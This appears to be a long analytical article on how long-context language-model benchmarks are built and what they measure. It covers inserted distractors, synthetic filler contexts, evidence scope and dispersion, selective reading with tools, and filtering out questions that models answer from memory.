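LV-Eval, another benchmark from 2024, inserts confusing facts that resemble the evidence but do not answer the question. It also replaces keywords and phrases in the text so that a model can't rely on what it memorized in training.

The invented question about the painter Ines Varga, from the first section, illustrates both changes. As a confusing fact, the builder might add that Inez Vargas, a sculptor, is a native of Brenholt. A model that mixed up the two names would then look for the architect of the Brenholt library. For the replacement, the builder might change Tolmere to "Ostrava Hill" in every passage, and in the reference answer where necessary. ∞Bench renames novels on the same principle, but renaming may work better here because two short passages have no famous plot for a model to recognize.

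Confusing facts need to be written carefully so that they don't contradict the evidence. If one did, a model would be right to decline to answer, but the grader would mark it wrong.

LV-Eval comes in five lengths, from 16,000 to 256,000 words. Later builders have focused more on how to choose the added text. HaystackCraft, for example, selects passages with several kinds of search system. Loong avoids this choice by using sets of documents in which every document matters to the answer.

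### Contexts of 100 million tokens

Random Wikipedia filler is still in use. In *UNREAL* (October 2026), Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues presented a method for a language model to search a text for evidence using its own internal representations. To test it at lengths that no existing benchmark reached, they used this filler to build contexts of ten sizes, from 8,000 to 100 million tokens.

Kinderman and colleagues drew 500 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Natural Questions. The filler comes from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, divided into about 21 million passages with a median length of about 141 tokens. They shuffled this collection once and removed every gold passage for the four datasets' validation questions. To build a context, they take passages from the start of the shuffled collection until they reach the target length, and insert the question's gold passages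 at random depths. Each gold passage's depth, as a fraction of the context, stays the same at all ten lengths.

A question with two gold passages of median size has about 282 tokens of evidence. For the same question, this evidence makes up 3.5 percent of the shortest context and about three millionths of the longest, which contains about 700,000 other passages.

The distance between the gold passages changes with the length of the context, although Kinderman and colleagues describe the amount of surrounding text as the only thing that changes. If one passage is 20 percent of the way through and the other 70 percent, they are 4,000 tokens apart in the shortest context and 50 million apart in the longest. A drop in accuracy on multi-hop questions could come from the extra filler, the greater distance or both.

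Models that read the full context became sharply less accurate as it grew, and Kinderman and colleagues stopped running that condition when it became too expensive. At 10 million tokens and above, the contexts exceed the million-token windows of today's leading models, so a system has to search them and pass a small selection to the model. The upper end of the range therefore tests retrieval from a collection and measures little of how a model reads a long text. Kinderman and colleagues want benchmarks to separate questions with sparse evidence from those that require information from a large fraction of the input.

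### What the method gains

The most obvious advantage of building contexts this way is length. *LongBench Pro* (2026) has 1,500 naturally occurring samples in English and Chinese and stops at 256,000 tokens, while the longest UNREAL context is about 400 times as long. *LongBench Pro* describes a choice between synthetic tasks, which underrepresent real-world complexity, and manual annotation, which is too costly to extend to extreme lengths.

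Joining passages is the cheaper way to build a benchmark at every length. MuSiQue's crowdsourcing cost about $11,000, or 44 cents per question, a small fraction of what QuALITY or LongBench v2 cost. Reusing existing questions costs nothing, and a program can add the filler. Scoring is also easy because the answers are usually names, dates or numbers. RULER's grader checks whether the expected string appears in the model's output.

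The builder also knows where the evidence is, which is rarely true of a 200,000-token novel. This knowledge may be incomplete when the filler comes from the same encyclopedia as the evidence. Kinderman and colleagues removed the passages that the datasets label as gold, but another article may state the same fact. Their longest context contains about three percent of the Wikipedia collection, so the risk is probably small for any one question, though it grows with length. Trivedi and colleagues were stricter with their unanswerable questions and made sure that the missing answer appeared in none of the paragraphs.

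Because researchers control the length of the input, they can compare the same model's scores at different lengths. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models with claimed context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and only about half still performed satisfactorily at that length. They counted a score as satisfactory if it matched that of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 4,000 tokens. A different threshold would change the length at which each model falls short, but scores would still decline as inputs grew longer.

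### Lost in the middle

Some findings would be nearly impossible to obtain from realistic text. The best-known is "lost in the middle", which Nelson Liu, Kevin Lin and colleagues reported in a 2023 paper of that name. They tested models on questions that a single Wikipedia passage could answer. They surrounded that passage with distractors and moved it to different positions, leaving the question and the other passages unchanged. The models usually did worse when the passage was in the middle than when it was near either end.

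Only the position changed, so it must have caused the difference. A comparable experiment on a novel would require moving the scene with the answer from the middle to the first page, which would change the story and perhaps the answer. Comparing different questions about early and late scenes would not isolate the effect of position either, since one set might be harder.

The finding soon influenced tests with realistic documents. Three doctoral students wrote the MultiFieldQA questions for LongBench and spread the evidence fairly randomly through the documents, so that models would not benefit from answers clustered at the beginning or end.

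The 2023 result may not hold for the models of late 2026. In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues found that almost all their models were nearly perfect on the simplest needle test, so those models couldn't have been regularly missing needles in the middle. The same models did worse on harder tasks as the context grew, but that decline may or may not depend on where the evidence was. The UNREAL contexts would suit a new test of position because each gold passage has a known depth, but Kinderman and colleagues report their results by length. It is still an open question whether current models miss evidence in the middle of very long inputs when answering multi-hop questions.

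## Do the two kinds test reading comprehension and fact retrieval?

Li and colleagues associate realistic texts with reading comprehension, and synthetic texts with finding and checking facts. Some of the items described so far fit this division badly. The question of where Valancourt lost his wealth comes from a novel but depends on one sentence, while RULER's word-counting task is synthetic and requires the whole text. To test the division, we need a way to describe what answering a question requires, regardless of where its text came from.

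### Scope and dispersion

*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) draws on a survey of earlier work to place tasks on two axes, scope and dispersion. Scope is the minimum amount of information that a task requires, in whatever unit suits the task, such as sentences or table cells. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find in the context. It rises when the document expresses the information more obscurely, has more unneeded text between the pieces, or repeats them in fewer places.

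Their example is the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's population is low in both scope and dispersion. Counting the syllables in the article requires reading every word, so the scope is large, but nothing is hard to find. Asking whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy raises the dispersion, because the reader has to find information in two separate places. Asking what makes the city prominent on the world stage is high in both scope and dispersion. All four questions are about the same realistic text at the same length.

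Goldman and colleagues argue that the usual division into natural and artificial tasks can't explain what makes long texts difficult, because it applies just as well to short ones. They accept that synthetic needle tests are easier than natural equivalents, but add that many simple questions about natural documents test the same retrieval ability.

Goldman and colleagues' survey places the realistic benchmarks NarrativeQA and QASPER near needle tests, at the low end of dispersion. MuSiQue, which joins Wikipedia passages, ranks higher because a reader has to find at least two of them. Li and colleagues' pairing would suggest roughly the opposite. The survey's placement is debatable because the *Jacob's Ladder* question in NarrativeQA needs two distant scenes, and many QASPER answers draw on several paragraphs. Goldman and colleagues admit to a good deal of subjective judgment, and their chart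 shows question answering in more than one quadrant.

### Four tasks on the two axes

The placements in this table are judgments of the same kind.

| Task | Example | Scope | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test | The "magic number" for a given keyword, inserted in essays | Very low: one sentence | Low: the needle contains the keyword |
| Multi-hop Wikipedia question | The earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before *Apple* came out | Low: about 100 words | Medium: two passages among many similar ones |
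| Detail question about a novel | What a minor character wears in one scene | Very low: one sentence | Medium or high: one mention, perhaps in unexpected words |
| Question about a whole plot | How the heroine's opinion of Valancourt changes over *The Mysteries of Udolpho* | High: many scenes | High: the evidence is often implicit and mixed with other events |

NovelQA's detail questions don't fit neatly into the pairing of realistic benchmarks with reading comprehension and synthetic ones with fact retrieval. *Storyline Trees* (2026), a paper on retrieving evidence from novels, describes them as questions about minor facts, usually with a very small local context and often peripheral to the plot. Such a question is similar in scope to a needle test, although its text is a 200,000-token novel. It may still be harder, because a reader who doesn't know how the novelist phrased the detail has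 no obvious word to search for.

Other kinds of text can fill most of these positions too. Goldman and colleagues treat finding a company's 2015 earnings in a long financial report as a needle task. *NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses chains of one to four steps, as the Wikipedia datasets do, but builds them on excerpts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens from 83 novels. All seven models tested became less accurate as the steps and the length increased. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a test of search in legal texts, rates its own datasets as low in scope, because the system only has to find one chunk, but high enough in dispersion to count as long-context tasks.

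The pairing is most convincing for questions with both large scope and high dispersion. Goldman and colleagues surveyed the field and found few tasks of any kind with both. The tasks with the largest scope were artificial ones, such as listing the most common words, and they had low dispersion. A program can easily generate a text in which every word affects the answer, but it would struggle to generate one whose meaning develops over several hundred pages. Realistic text makes questions with both large scope and high dispersion possible, but the question writers still have to ask them. *PRELUDE* (2025), a benchmark designed to require global comprehension, reports that 88 percent of its examples need evidence from more than one part of the text.

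### Measuring the two properties

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, replaced the judgments with formulas. Let L be the number of tokens in the context, S the number of tokens of evidence, and H the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Then:

- scope = S / L
- dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Scope is the share of the context that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.

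Suppose a 10,000-token context has two gold passages of 100 tokens each, starting 20 and 70 percent of the way through. The scope is 2 percent and the dispersion is 0.5. Adding filler until the context has 100,000 tokens, while keeping the passages at the same relative depths, lowers the scope to 0.2 percent and leaves the dispersion at 0.5. Under Goldman and colleagues' definitions, the scope instead stays the same, because the question needs the same 200 tokens, and the dispersion rises, because more unneeded text surrounds them.

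The formulas also don't measure obscurity. They give a dispersion of zero both to a detail that a novel mentions once, in unexpected words, and to a needle that repeats the question's keyword, because in each case the evidence is in one piece.

Qin and colleagues applied the formulas to LURCH, a set of 6,550 questions from 17 existing tasks, with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They kept only "naturally occurring" contexts but allowed ones built by appending real documents, so LURCH includes a version of HotpotQA with added Wikipedia articles. The evidence in that version is narrow and close together. In SciTrek, models count and compare things across scientific articles, and the evidence is broader and much more dispersed. HotpotQA's evidence is probably close together partly because this version appends the extra articles to the original passages, which serve as the evidence. LongBench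 shuffles its passages, so the evidence for the same questions would probably be more dispersed there.

In LURCH, the evidence for a question makes up a median of 0.66 percent of the context, or about 680 tokens in a context of median length. This is similar to the individual items in the previous two sections, but the way questions were selected lowers the figure. Where a source did not mark its evidence, one model extracted candidate passages, and Qin and colleagues kept the question only if another model answered it correctly from those passages in all three attempts. A question about how a whole plot develops would probably fail that check.

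Scope and dispersion had modest effects on the scores of four 2026 models. Within a task, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of scope was associated with a drop of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for dispersion and 1.7 for context length. One of the models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored slightly higher as scope increased. Extra length lowered scores more when the evidence was dispersed, by 2.0 points instead of 1.1. Qin and colleagues also measured reasoning depth, the number of steps that depend on earlier ones, which had about as large an effect as length.

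A question's task predicted its score far better than all three properties together. Scope and dispersion therefore help describe what a benchmark requires, but they leave most of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

### Full and partial questions in LongBench Pro

*LongBench Pro* allows a comparison within natural text because it labels each of its 1,500 samples by how much of the document the task requires. "Full" tasks require a model to combine evidence from distant parts of the document, while "Partial" tasks depend mainly on a single passage. Of the 25 task types, 14 are Full (840 samples) and 11 are Partial (660 samples).

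One Partial question gives a model a film script and asks why, according to a character in one dining-room scene, people's thoughts are vulnerable in dreams. One Full task gives the model an article whose nine parts have been shuffled and asks for the correct order.

The models compared by this label, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 7.3 to 10.8 points lower on Full tasks than on Partial ones. Every document is natural, so a difference between natural and synthetic text can't explain the gap. The label also shows that in a benchmark built from natural documents, 44 percent of the questions can each be about one local stretch of text.

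The gap is weaker evidence about comprehension, because some Full tasks require very little of it and some Partial tasks require a lot. The Full tasks include listing every misspelled word and ranking "would", "this", "that", "went" and "have" by frequency, which closely resemble RULER's word-counting tasks. One Partial task describes a joint investment scheme in a debt crisis and asks whether an English court should support an application to liquidate the scheme.

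The labels can also be disputed. One example of a Full task is to infer something about a character from a conversation among coach passengers, which sounds like a single scene. *LongBench Pro* reports that an audit of 300 samples found the labels and other attributes correct in 99.3 percent of cases, so the doubt may be more about how Full is defined than about how the label was applied.

Scoring also differs between tasks. A response to an ordering task earns credit for each pair in the right order, while a response to a calculation task must contain the exact answer. Average scores range from above 80 on retrieval and ordering to below 49 on finding inconsistencies and tracking dialogue. Each of these categories contains both Full and Partial tasks, so the kind of task seems to matter more than whether the evidence is local.

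### Reading selectively

If realistic benchmarks tested comprehension of whole texts, a model that read only excerpts should do badly on them. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment relevant to this, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

In the baseline condition, the model was supposed to receive the entire input. In the other condition, the documents were text files that the model had to explore with command-line tools:

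1. The model receives the question, a list of the files and instructions to read only what it needs.
2. It searches the files for names or phrases, and the tool returns the matching lines.
3. It reads a window around a promising match, with a default size of 6,000 characters and a maximum of 8,000.
4. It searches again, with other terms if necessary, until it can answer.
5. If the conversation reaches a set length, often 12,000 tokens, the model writes a short summary of its progress and continues in a new conversation with only the task and that summary. Belcak and colleagues call this compaction.

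They used three benchmarks of real documents and four needle-style tests. The table gives percentages for the strictest limit on each benchmark, which was 48,000 tokens for the basic needle test and 16,000 for all the others.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full input → selective | Change | GPT 5.6 Sol, full input → selective | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Real documents* | | | | |
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 → 67.6 | −0.4 | 70.8 → 72.6 | +1.8 |
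| Loong (average score) | 70.1 → 79.3 | +9.2 | 79.3 → 82.7 | +3.4 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 → 84.0 | +19.0 | 82.0 → 83.0 | +1.0 |
| *Needle-style tests* | | | | |
| Needle in a haystack | 60.0 → 100.0 | +40.0 | 80.0 → 100.0 | +20.0 |
| RULER (share of answers found) | 62.5 → 95.7 | +33.2 | 65.5 → 96.4 | +30.9 |
| Counting-Stars (all answers right) | 65.1 → 81.2 | +16.1 | 76.6 → 81.2 | +4.6 |
| BABILong | 67.1 → 92.0 | +24.9 | 70.7 → 94.0 | +23.3 |

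Selective reading helped much more on the needle-style tests than on real documents. For Opus 4.5, the simple average of the changes in the table is 29 points on the needle-style tests and 9 on real documents. For GPT 5.6 Sol, it is 20 points on the needle-style tests and 2 on real documents. Across all seven benchmarks and all limits, the change in score from selective reading ranged from −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus 4.5 and from +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT 5.6 Sol.

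Much of this difference probably comes from the baselines. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, so it could not have fit the full RULER contexts, which were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long. The difference is therefore weaker support for Li and colleagues' pairing than it looks, although a search tool should help most where the task is retrieval.

GPT 5.6 Sol has a window of about a million tokens, but it doesn't seem to have received all of the longest texts either. The BABILong questions came in five lengths from 64,000 to a million tokens. If the lengths were equally common, the average must have been at least 250,000 tokens, but the reported total for the baseline works out to about 126,000 per question. A model that receives half of a text will miss many of the needles, however good its reading comprehension is.

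Half of LongBench v2's 503 contexts are longer than 54,000 words, so sending each document once should take at least 18 million tokens. GPT 5.6 Sol's baseline used only 9.1 million tokens of new input, plus 47 million that repeated text already sent. With selective reading, the figures were almost the same, at 9.6 million and 49.5 million. Unless earlier runs had left the documents in the cache, the model was probably reading selectively in both conditions, which would explain why its score hardly changed.

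AA-LCR and Counting-Stars give the fairest comparison because their texts fit in the context windows of both Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Counting-Stars scatters 32 marked numbers through a text of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the model must report all of them. With selective reading, Opus 4.5 gained 19 points on AA-LCR, which uses real documents, and 16 on Counting-Stars. GPT 5.6 Sol gained 1 point on AA-LCR, where each point is one question, and 5 on Counting-Stars. These results do not clearly show that selective reading helps more with one kind of text than the other.

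### What selective reading shows about comprehension

The models read only a small part of the real documents. On AA-LCR, under the strictest limit, Opus 4.5 read at most 29,000 tokens of new text per question and GPT 5.6 Sol at most 11,000, out of roughly 100,000 in the full input. On Loong, whose questions are meant to depend on every document supplied, Opus 4.5 read about 35,000 tokens and GPT 5.6 Sol about 19,000, out of 170,000. These counts include instructions and summaries, so they overstate how much of the documents the models read. Belcak and colleagues conclude that the tasks require little information despite their long inputs.

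However, a model can read little and still understand what it reads. One AA-LCR question asks for a ranking of industries by consumer-related infringements over three decades, excluding broadcasting. The four documents total about 404,000 characters. The model searched for several phrases that such a report might use, including "infringement notices" and "enforceable undertakings", and then read 28 lines of one report. Those lines listed 12 notices for airlines and 4 for the accommodation industry, and mentioned 10 contraventions by a single broadcaster. The model had to guess the report's vocabulary, recognize the right figures and leave out the broadcaster. It both retrieved facts and understood a passage, and the two are hard to separate here.

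If "comprehension" means working out which passages matter and what they imply, AA-LCR tests it more than a basic needle test does, although neither requires a model to read everything. Belcak and colleagues attribute the perfect scores on the basic needle test to words that the question shares with the inserted needle.

The amount of text a model reads is also a poor measure of scope when the model has tools. Two of RULER's 13 tasks ask for the most common words in the whole context. Both models got more than 94 percent of all RULER answers exactly right, so if the tasks carried equal weight, they must have solved most of these. They usually did so without compaction, on texts at least 16 times as long as the limit. Probably a command counted the words and the models saw only the totals, even though the answers depended on the whole text.

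No such command exists for a question about how a character changes over a novel. LongBench v2 includes some novels, but none of the seven benchmarks focuses on questions like this, or like the NoCha pairs that require reasoning over the whole book. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out tasks that benefit from a long context.

Even success on such questions would not show that the questions need little text. The limit restricts how much text a model holds at one time, but compaction lets it keep reading. GPT 5.6 Sol compacted its context 61 times on one Loong question. At 12,000 tokens a round, a model could read all of *War and Peace*, about 753,000 tokens, in a little over 60 rounds of reading and note-taking while keeping its context short throughout.

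## Can models answer without the context?

A model can sometimes answer a question without the context because it learned the answer in training or can guess it. The no-context test, also called closed-book testing, checks for this by giving the model only the question.

One MuSiQue question is who succeeded the first President of Namibia. A model that learned some Namibian history in training can answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba" without any of the 20 paragraphs supplied. The paragraphs are still on topic and sufficient, but the correct answer doesn't show that the model found the gold passages or read anything. Adding 10,000 words of distractors might not change its score either. Whether a model needs a passage depends partly on what it has already learned, so a benchmark's builder can't infer from correct answers alone that the text was relevant to the model.

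### How many questions survive

Before comparing RAG with giving a model the full input, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o every question without the context. They removed the questions for which GPT-4o's answer exactly matched the reference, which left 13,628 of 19,188 (71 percent). They had earlier run the same filter on a smaller sample from the same sources.

| Question set | Source of the text | Kept, full set | Kept, smaller sample |
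|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 34% | 20% |
| NovelQA | Novels | 38% | 52% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Wikipedia | 45% | 51% |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 51% | 47% |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia | 78% | 70% |
| NarrativeQA | Books and film scripts | 85% | 86% |
| QASPER | Research papers | 98% | 99% |
| QuALITY | Stories and magazine articles | 100% | 100% |

(The full-set counts for MuSiQue, 1,663 of 2,200, actually work out to 76 percent.)

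The share of questions lost did not depend consistently on whether the texts were realistic or synthetic. The four Wikipedia sets together kept 54 percent of their questions and the other eight sets kept 83 percent, but the shares varied widely within each group. NovelQA, which uses complete novels, lost a larger share than HotpotQA, and MuSiQue kept about twice as large a share as NovelQA. A set of questions on Coursera's online courses lost the largest share, keeping 32 percent.

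Whether a model can answer without the context seems to depend more on how widely the information circulates than on how the context was built. Far more people have written about famous novels, heads of state and introductory course material than about a particular experiment in a natural language processing paper.

### Guesses and refusals

The filter removed none of QuALITY's 2,725 questions, which is implausible if GPT-4o was guessing. Each question has four options, so random guesses would be right 25 percent of the time, and the filter would have removed about 680 questions. It also removed none of the 962 questions in TOEFL-QA, a multiple-choice set from English exams.

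GPT-4o probably declined to answer, or answered in a form that the exact-match rule rejected. Declining would be reasonable when a question asks about a character without naming the story. If the model declined, the 100 percent doesn't show that the questions are hard to guess, because the model didn't guess. A model that has the text and must choose an option will sometimes be right by luck.

NovelQA questions also have four options, and Li and colleagues used that form. Here GPT-4o evidently did answer, since it got 62 percent right. Suppose it knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed at random on the rest. The share it got right, *c*, would then be:

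- c = k + (1 − k) / 4
- k = (c − 0.25) / 0.75 = (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.49

By this estimate, GPT-4o knew about 49 percent of the answers and guessed another 13 percent correctly. If so, it only guessed the answers to about 290 of the 1,414 questions that the filter removed from NovelQA, and a reader may well need the book to answer those.

The true share is probably lower than 49 percent. Wang, Ning and colleagues note in *About NovelQA*, the dataset's website, that several yes/no questions have only two options. If a tenth of the questions had two options, random guessing would score 27.5 percent and the estimate would fall to 48 percent. A bigger problem is that the formula treats all wrong options as equally plausible, when a model can often rule some out.

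In an earlier test, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the novels' titles and the questions. It answered 60.9 percent correctly when choosing from four options, which the formula converts to 48 percent known, but only 34.3 percent when it had to write its own answers. Giving it the novels as well raised these scores to only 71.8 and 46.9 percent, although the longer books didn't fit in GPT-4's context window.

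For free-text answers, the exact-match rule instead keeps some questions that the model can answer from memory, because it would reject a correct answer worded differently from the reference, such as "Dana's baby boy" for "her son". This probably explains part of the gap between NovelQA and NarrativeQA, which both take many of their books from Project Gutenberg. Guessing also affects some free-text questions. For example, a question about which of two mountains is higher names both, so a guess is right half the time. If a quarter of HotpotQA's questions are such comparisons, guessing could account for up to 12 of the 49 percentage points it lost.

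Li and colleagues describe the filtering rates in the sample and the full set as similar. That is fair for ten of the 12 datasets, where the rates differ by eight points or less. The exceptions are Natural Questions, where the filter kept 20 percent of questions in the sample and 34 percent in the full set, and NovelQA, where it kept 52 percent and 38 percent. With the same correction for guessing, the NovelQA sample implies that GPT-4o knew 31 percent of the answers, compared with 49 percent for the full set. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large with 210 questions, but the choice of novels might. Each annotator typically wrote 20 to 30 questions on a book, so the sample could have come from as few as seven books.

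### What models remember

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, reproduced 94 to 98 percent of *The Great Gatsby*, *1984* and *Frankenstein*, but only 0.1 percent of *Catch-22*. A book's fame is evidently an unreliable guide to whether a model can recite it. Still, memorization is regular enough that *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses 37 popular texts, including classic books, to estimate how large models are.

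A model can also know a novel's plot without being able to recite the book. Wang and colleagues point out that films, fan works and reviews repeat the main events and leave out small details, so models are more likely to have learned the main events. Questions about a plot's turning points are therefore the easiest to answer from memory, although they are the ones that designers of a reading comprehension benchmark would most want to ask.

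Models can also answer some questions about encyclopedia facts without the context. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models on Natural Questions and other question sets. Larger models answered more questions without context, and models of every size were more accurate when the answer appeared in their training data. Checks for leaked test questions can't solve this problem because they usually search the training data for the benchmark's own wording. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that a model may have learned the necessary facts from other documents.

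GPT-4o's rates are out of date, because newer models can answer more questions from memory. In 2023, *LongBench* reported that GPT-3.5 without context scored 31.7 out of 100 for word overlap on HotpotQA and 15.0 on MuSiQue. *Hi-Q* (2026) gives stricter exact-match scores for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, on 1,000 questions from each set: 29.4 percent on HotpotQA, 23.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 13.1 on MuSiQue. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 25.0 percent, nearly twice as high, on MuSiQue, the Wikipedia set that had kept the largest share of its questions after Li and colleagues' filter. The leading models of late 2026 can presumably answer even more, so a set filtered with GPT-4o probably contains many questions that they can answer from memory.

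The no-context test can also miss memorized material that a model recalls only when it sees the text. *LCM* (2026) describes this on OOLONG, a benchmark in which a model has to combine information from many items. Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognized the underlying data and answered from memory instead of combining the items. Something similar could happen with QuALITY, where a model that cannot identify the story from the question may recognize it from the first page.

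### Keeping memory out

The most direct remedy is to filter questions with several strong models. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions on 103 novels, began with 11,584 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia-style plot summaries and passages of the books. Four models then tried to answer each question from the title and question alone, and the question was removed if any of them answered correctly. This filter and two other checks left 1,124 questions, with the no-context filter accounting for most of the removals.

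When Du and colleagues retested Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the four, without the books, it got 10.4 percent of the remaining questions right, though in principle it had failed all of them the first time. Either its answers or the grading must vary between runs, so one failed attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks the answer. With the books it scored 79.6 percent, far more than memory explains.

Filtering also changes which questions a benchmark contains. Du and colleagues used the number of Google results to keep questions that people might plausibly want answered, but models can often answer those without the context. In Li and colleagues' collection, the filter reduced the Wikipedia sets' share of questions from 41 to 31 percent, which changes any average across the collection.

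*RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, uses a more cautious rule. Its three filtering models may abstain, and a question is removed only if more than one of them answers correctly, so a lucky guess is less likely to remove a question. The filter removed 190 of 1,604 questions. The paper warns that the same models' no-context scores on the remaining questions are too low to serve as an independent baseline, because the filter kept questions that those models had mostly failed.

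Using recent texts sacrifices the least realism, because they are ordinary documents, but they don't stay recent. Most of NoCha's novels date from 2023 or 2024, and later models may have trained on the books or their reviews. Unpublished documents stay useful for longer, though outsiders can't check a benchmark whose texts are secret. A new report may also repeat old facts that a model learned elsewhere. Even so, questions about published working documents can be hard to answer without the context. On LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues found that most models of 2024 scored 25 to 30 percent without context, where chance gives 25. By the formula above, a score of 30 percent means that the model knew about 7 percent of the answers.

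Changing names, as ∞Bench does in novels, keeps the rest of the text but can make it absurd. In *LV-Eval*, Yuan, Ning and colleagues illustrate their method by replacing Albert Einstein with David Beckham, so that the text presents Beckham as a German-American physicist and a founder of modern physics. The replacements do make it harder to answer from memory, cutting one model's no-context score on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA from 16.1 to 6.1 out of 100. But the model has to accept a document that contradicts what it knows, so a low score could mean that it rejected the false statement rather than failed to find it.

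Invented facts are a stronger safeguard against models answering from prior knowledge. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) describes CL-Bench, for which experts created material such as the legal system of a fictional country or a programming language with its own syntax. Other contexts alter real facts or use very specialized knowledge. Without the context, GPT-5.1 solved less than 1 percent of the tasks. Each context took about 20 hours of expert work, though programs can invent simpler facts with little effort, as in LongBioBench's artificial biographies. Invented facts make a test less realistic, because real readers rarely start from nothing. A lawyer reading a contract uses what she knows about contracts, and a test that makes such knowledge useless measures a less common kind of reading that relies only on the text.

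### Some context, but how much?

*LongBench* suggests subtracting a model's no-context score from its ordinary score to measure how much it gained from the text. This is better than reporting the ordinary score alone, but an average gain doesn't show which passages produced it. The difference can also be negative. In Yuan and colleagues' test with changed names, the model that scored 6.1 without context scored 2.0 with 256,000 words of it.

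Partial knowledge is harder to detect. A model may know that Anthony Ukpo was a Nigerian governor but not know Nigeria's debt-to-GDP ratio. Without context, it fails the question about the ratio for the country where Ukpo served in government. The filter therefore keeps this as a two-passage question, although the model needs only one of the passages. Models do use partial knowledge in practice. *Hi-Q* reports that when GPT-5 reworded the steps of MuSiQue questions for a search system, it often supplied linking names that the system had never retrieved. Li and colleagues say their filter ensures that later correct answers rely on external knowledge, but even if it does, those answers may rely on only part of the evidence.

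*PRELUDE* treats memorization and scattered evidence as separate criteria for judging a benchmark. To test for memorization, it has GPT-4o answer without any retrieved text. To test whether the evidence is scattered, it gives GPT-4o the question and the correct answer, has it pick the best supporting passage from 20 search results, and then has it answer from that passage alone. A benchmark's questions could be hard to answer from memory but easy to answer from a single passage.

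Models can't learn a random "magic number" in training, so they should almost never answer RULER's basic needle questions correctly without the context. But each question can be answered from the inserted sentence alone.

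## What changes when separate passages are joined?

Suppose chapter 20 of a novel contains the sentence "She gave it back to him that night." A reader needs chapter 2 to know that "it" is a ring, who "he" is, and why returning it ends an engagement. Encyclopedia articles rarely cause this difficulty, because each one names its subject in the first sentence and includes the background a reader needs. In a context made of 40 such articles, a reader can understand the thirtieth without having read the first 29.

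When separate passages are joined into one context, a model can judge the relevance of each passage on its own and forget most of them. A multi-hop question links the passages needed to answer it, but that link usually comes from the question, and the other passages stay irrelevant whatever comes later. A reader of a novel can't discard an early chapter as safely. Many NoCha pairs, for example, depend on the whole book.

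Joining passages also requires choosing their order, which a novel already fixes. The choice is arbitrary, since order doesn't change what any passage states, but it can change a model's score. *Haystack Engineering* (2025), the paper that introduced HaystackCraft, compared models' scores when passages were in the order a search system ranked them with their average scores over three random orders. The Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-1M models did better with the ranked order, and their advantage grew with the context. For some other models, the benefit was erratic or negative.

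In needle tests, the inserted fact may also look out of place. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes the needle as a string distinguished by its "clear irrelevance to the rest of the passage". A model might find such a string because it is odd, without working out how it relates to the question.

### Biographies among biographies

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, tried to remove that cue by making the needle and the haystack from the same kind of text. Their benchmark, LongBioBench, consists of biographies of invented people. A program gives each person a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, hobby, university, major and city of work. It then inserts these into sentence templates such as "The hobby of [name] is [hobby]." Biographies average about 105 tokens, so a 128,000-token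 context holds about 1,250. The simplest question asks for one attribute of one person.

Harder versions add a little of the dependence found in connected prose. In one, people describe themselves in the first person and give their names only at the start, so the model needs an earlier sentence to tell who "I" is in "I was born on 1993-06-26". In another, a biography says that an attribute is the same as another person's, and the model has to look that person up. These links are still much simpler than those in a novel. The first kind stays within a passage of about 100 tokens, and in the second, the text names the person to look up.

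Yang and colleagues tested 15 open models and three from OpenAI, all released in 2024 or early 2025, on contexts of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, almost all the models were nearly perfect on every task but one. Accuracy fell as the context grew on almost all tasks. GPT-4o and two Qwen2.5 models exceeded 85 percent on the tasks that mainly required finding information, but the best result on the reasoning tasks was 66.5 percent. No model reached 90 percent on the tasks that required citing the right biography or admitting that the information was missing. The hardest task was to find any two people with a given age difference. No model exceeded 30 percent on it at 128,000 tokens, although a longer context probably contains more correct pairs.

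Yang and colleagues tested whether it matters that the surrounding text resembles the relevant passages. They kept the biographies needed for each question and replaced all the others with Paul Graham's essays, the traditional haystack. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, accuracy on the simplest task was 7.9 percent lower among biographies than among essays. The gap grew to 28.3 percent and then 88.9 percent when the questions required more pieces of information. The researchers conclude that models use the mismatch between biographies and essays as a shortcut, especially on harder tasks.

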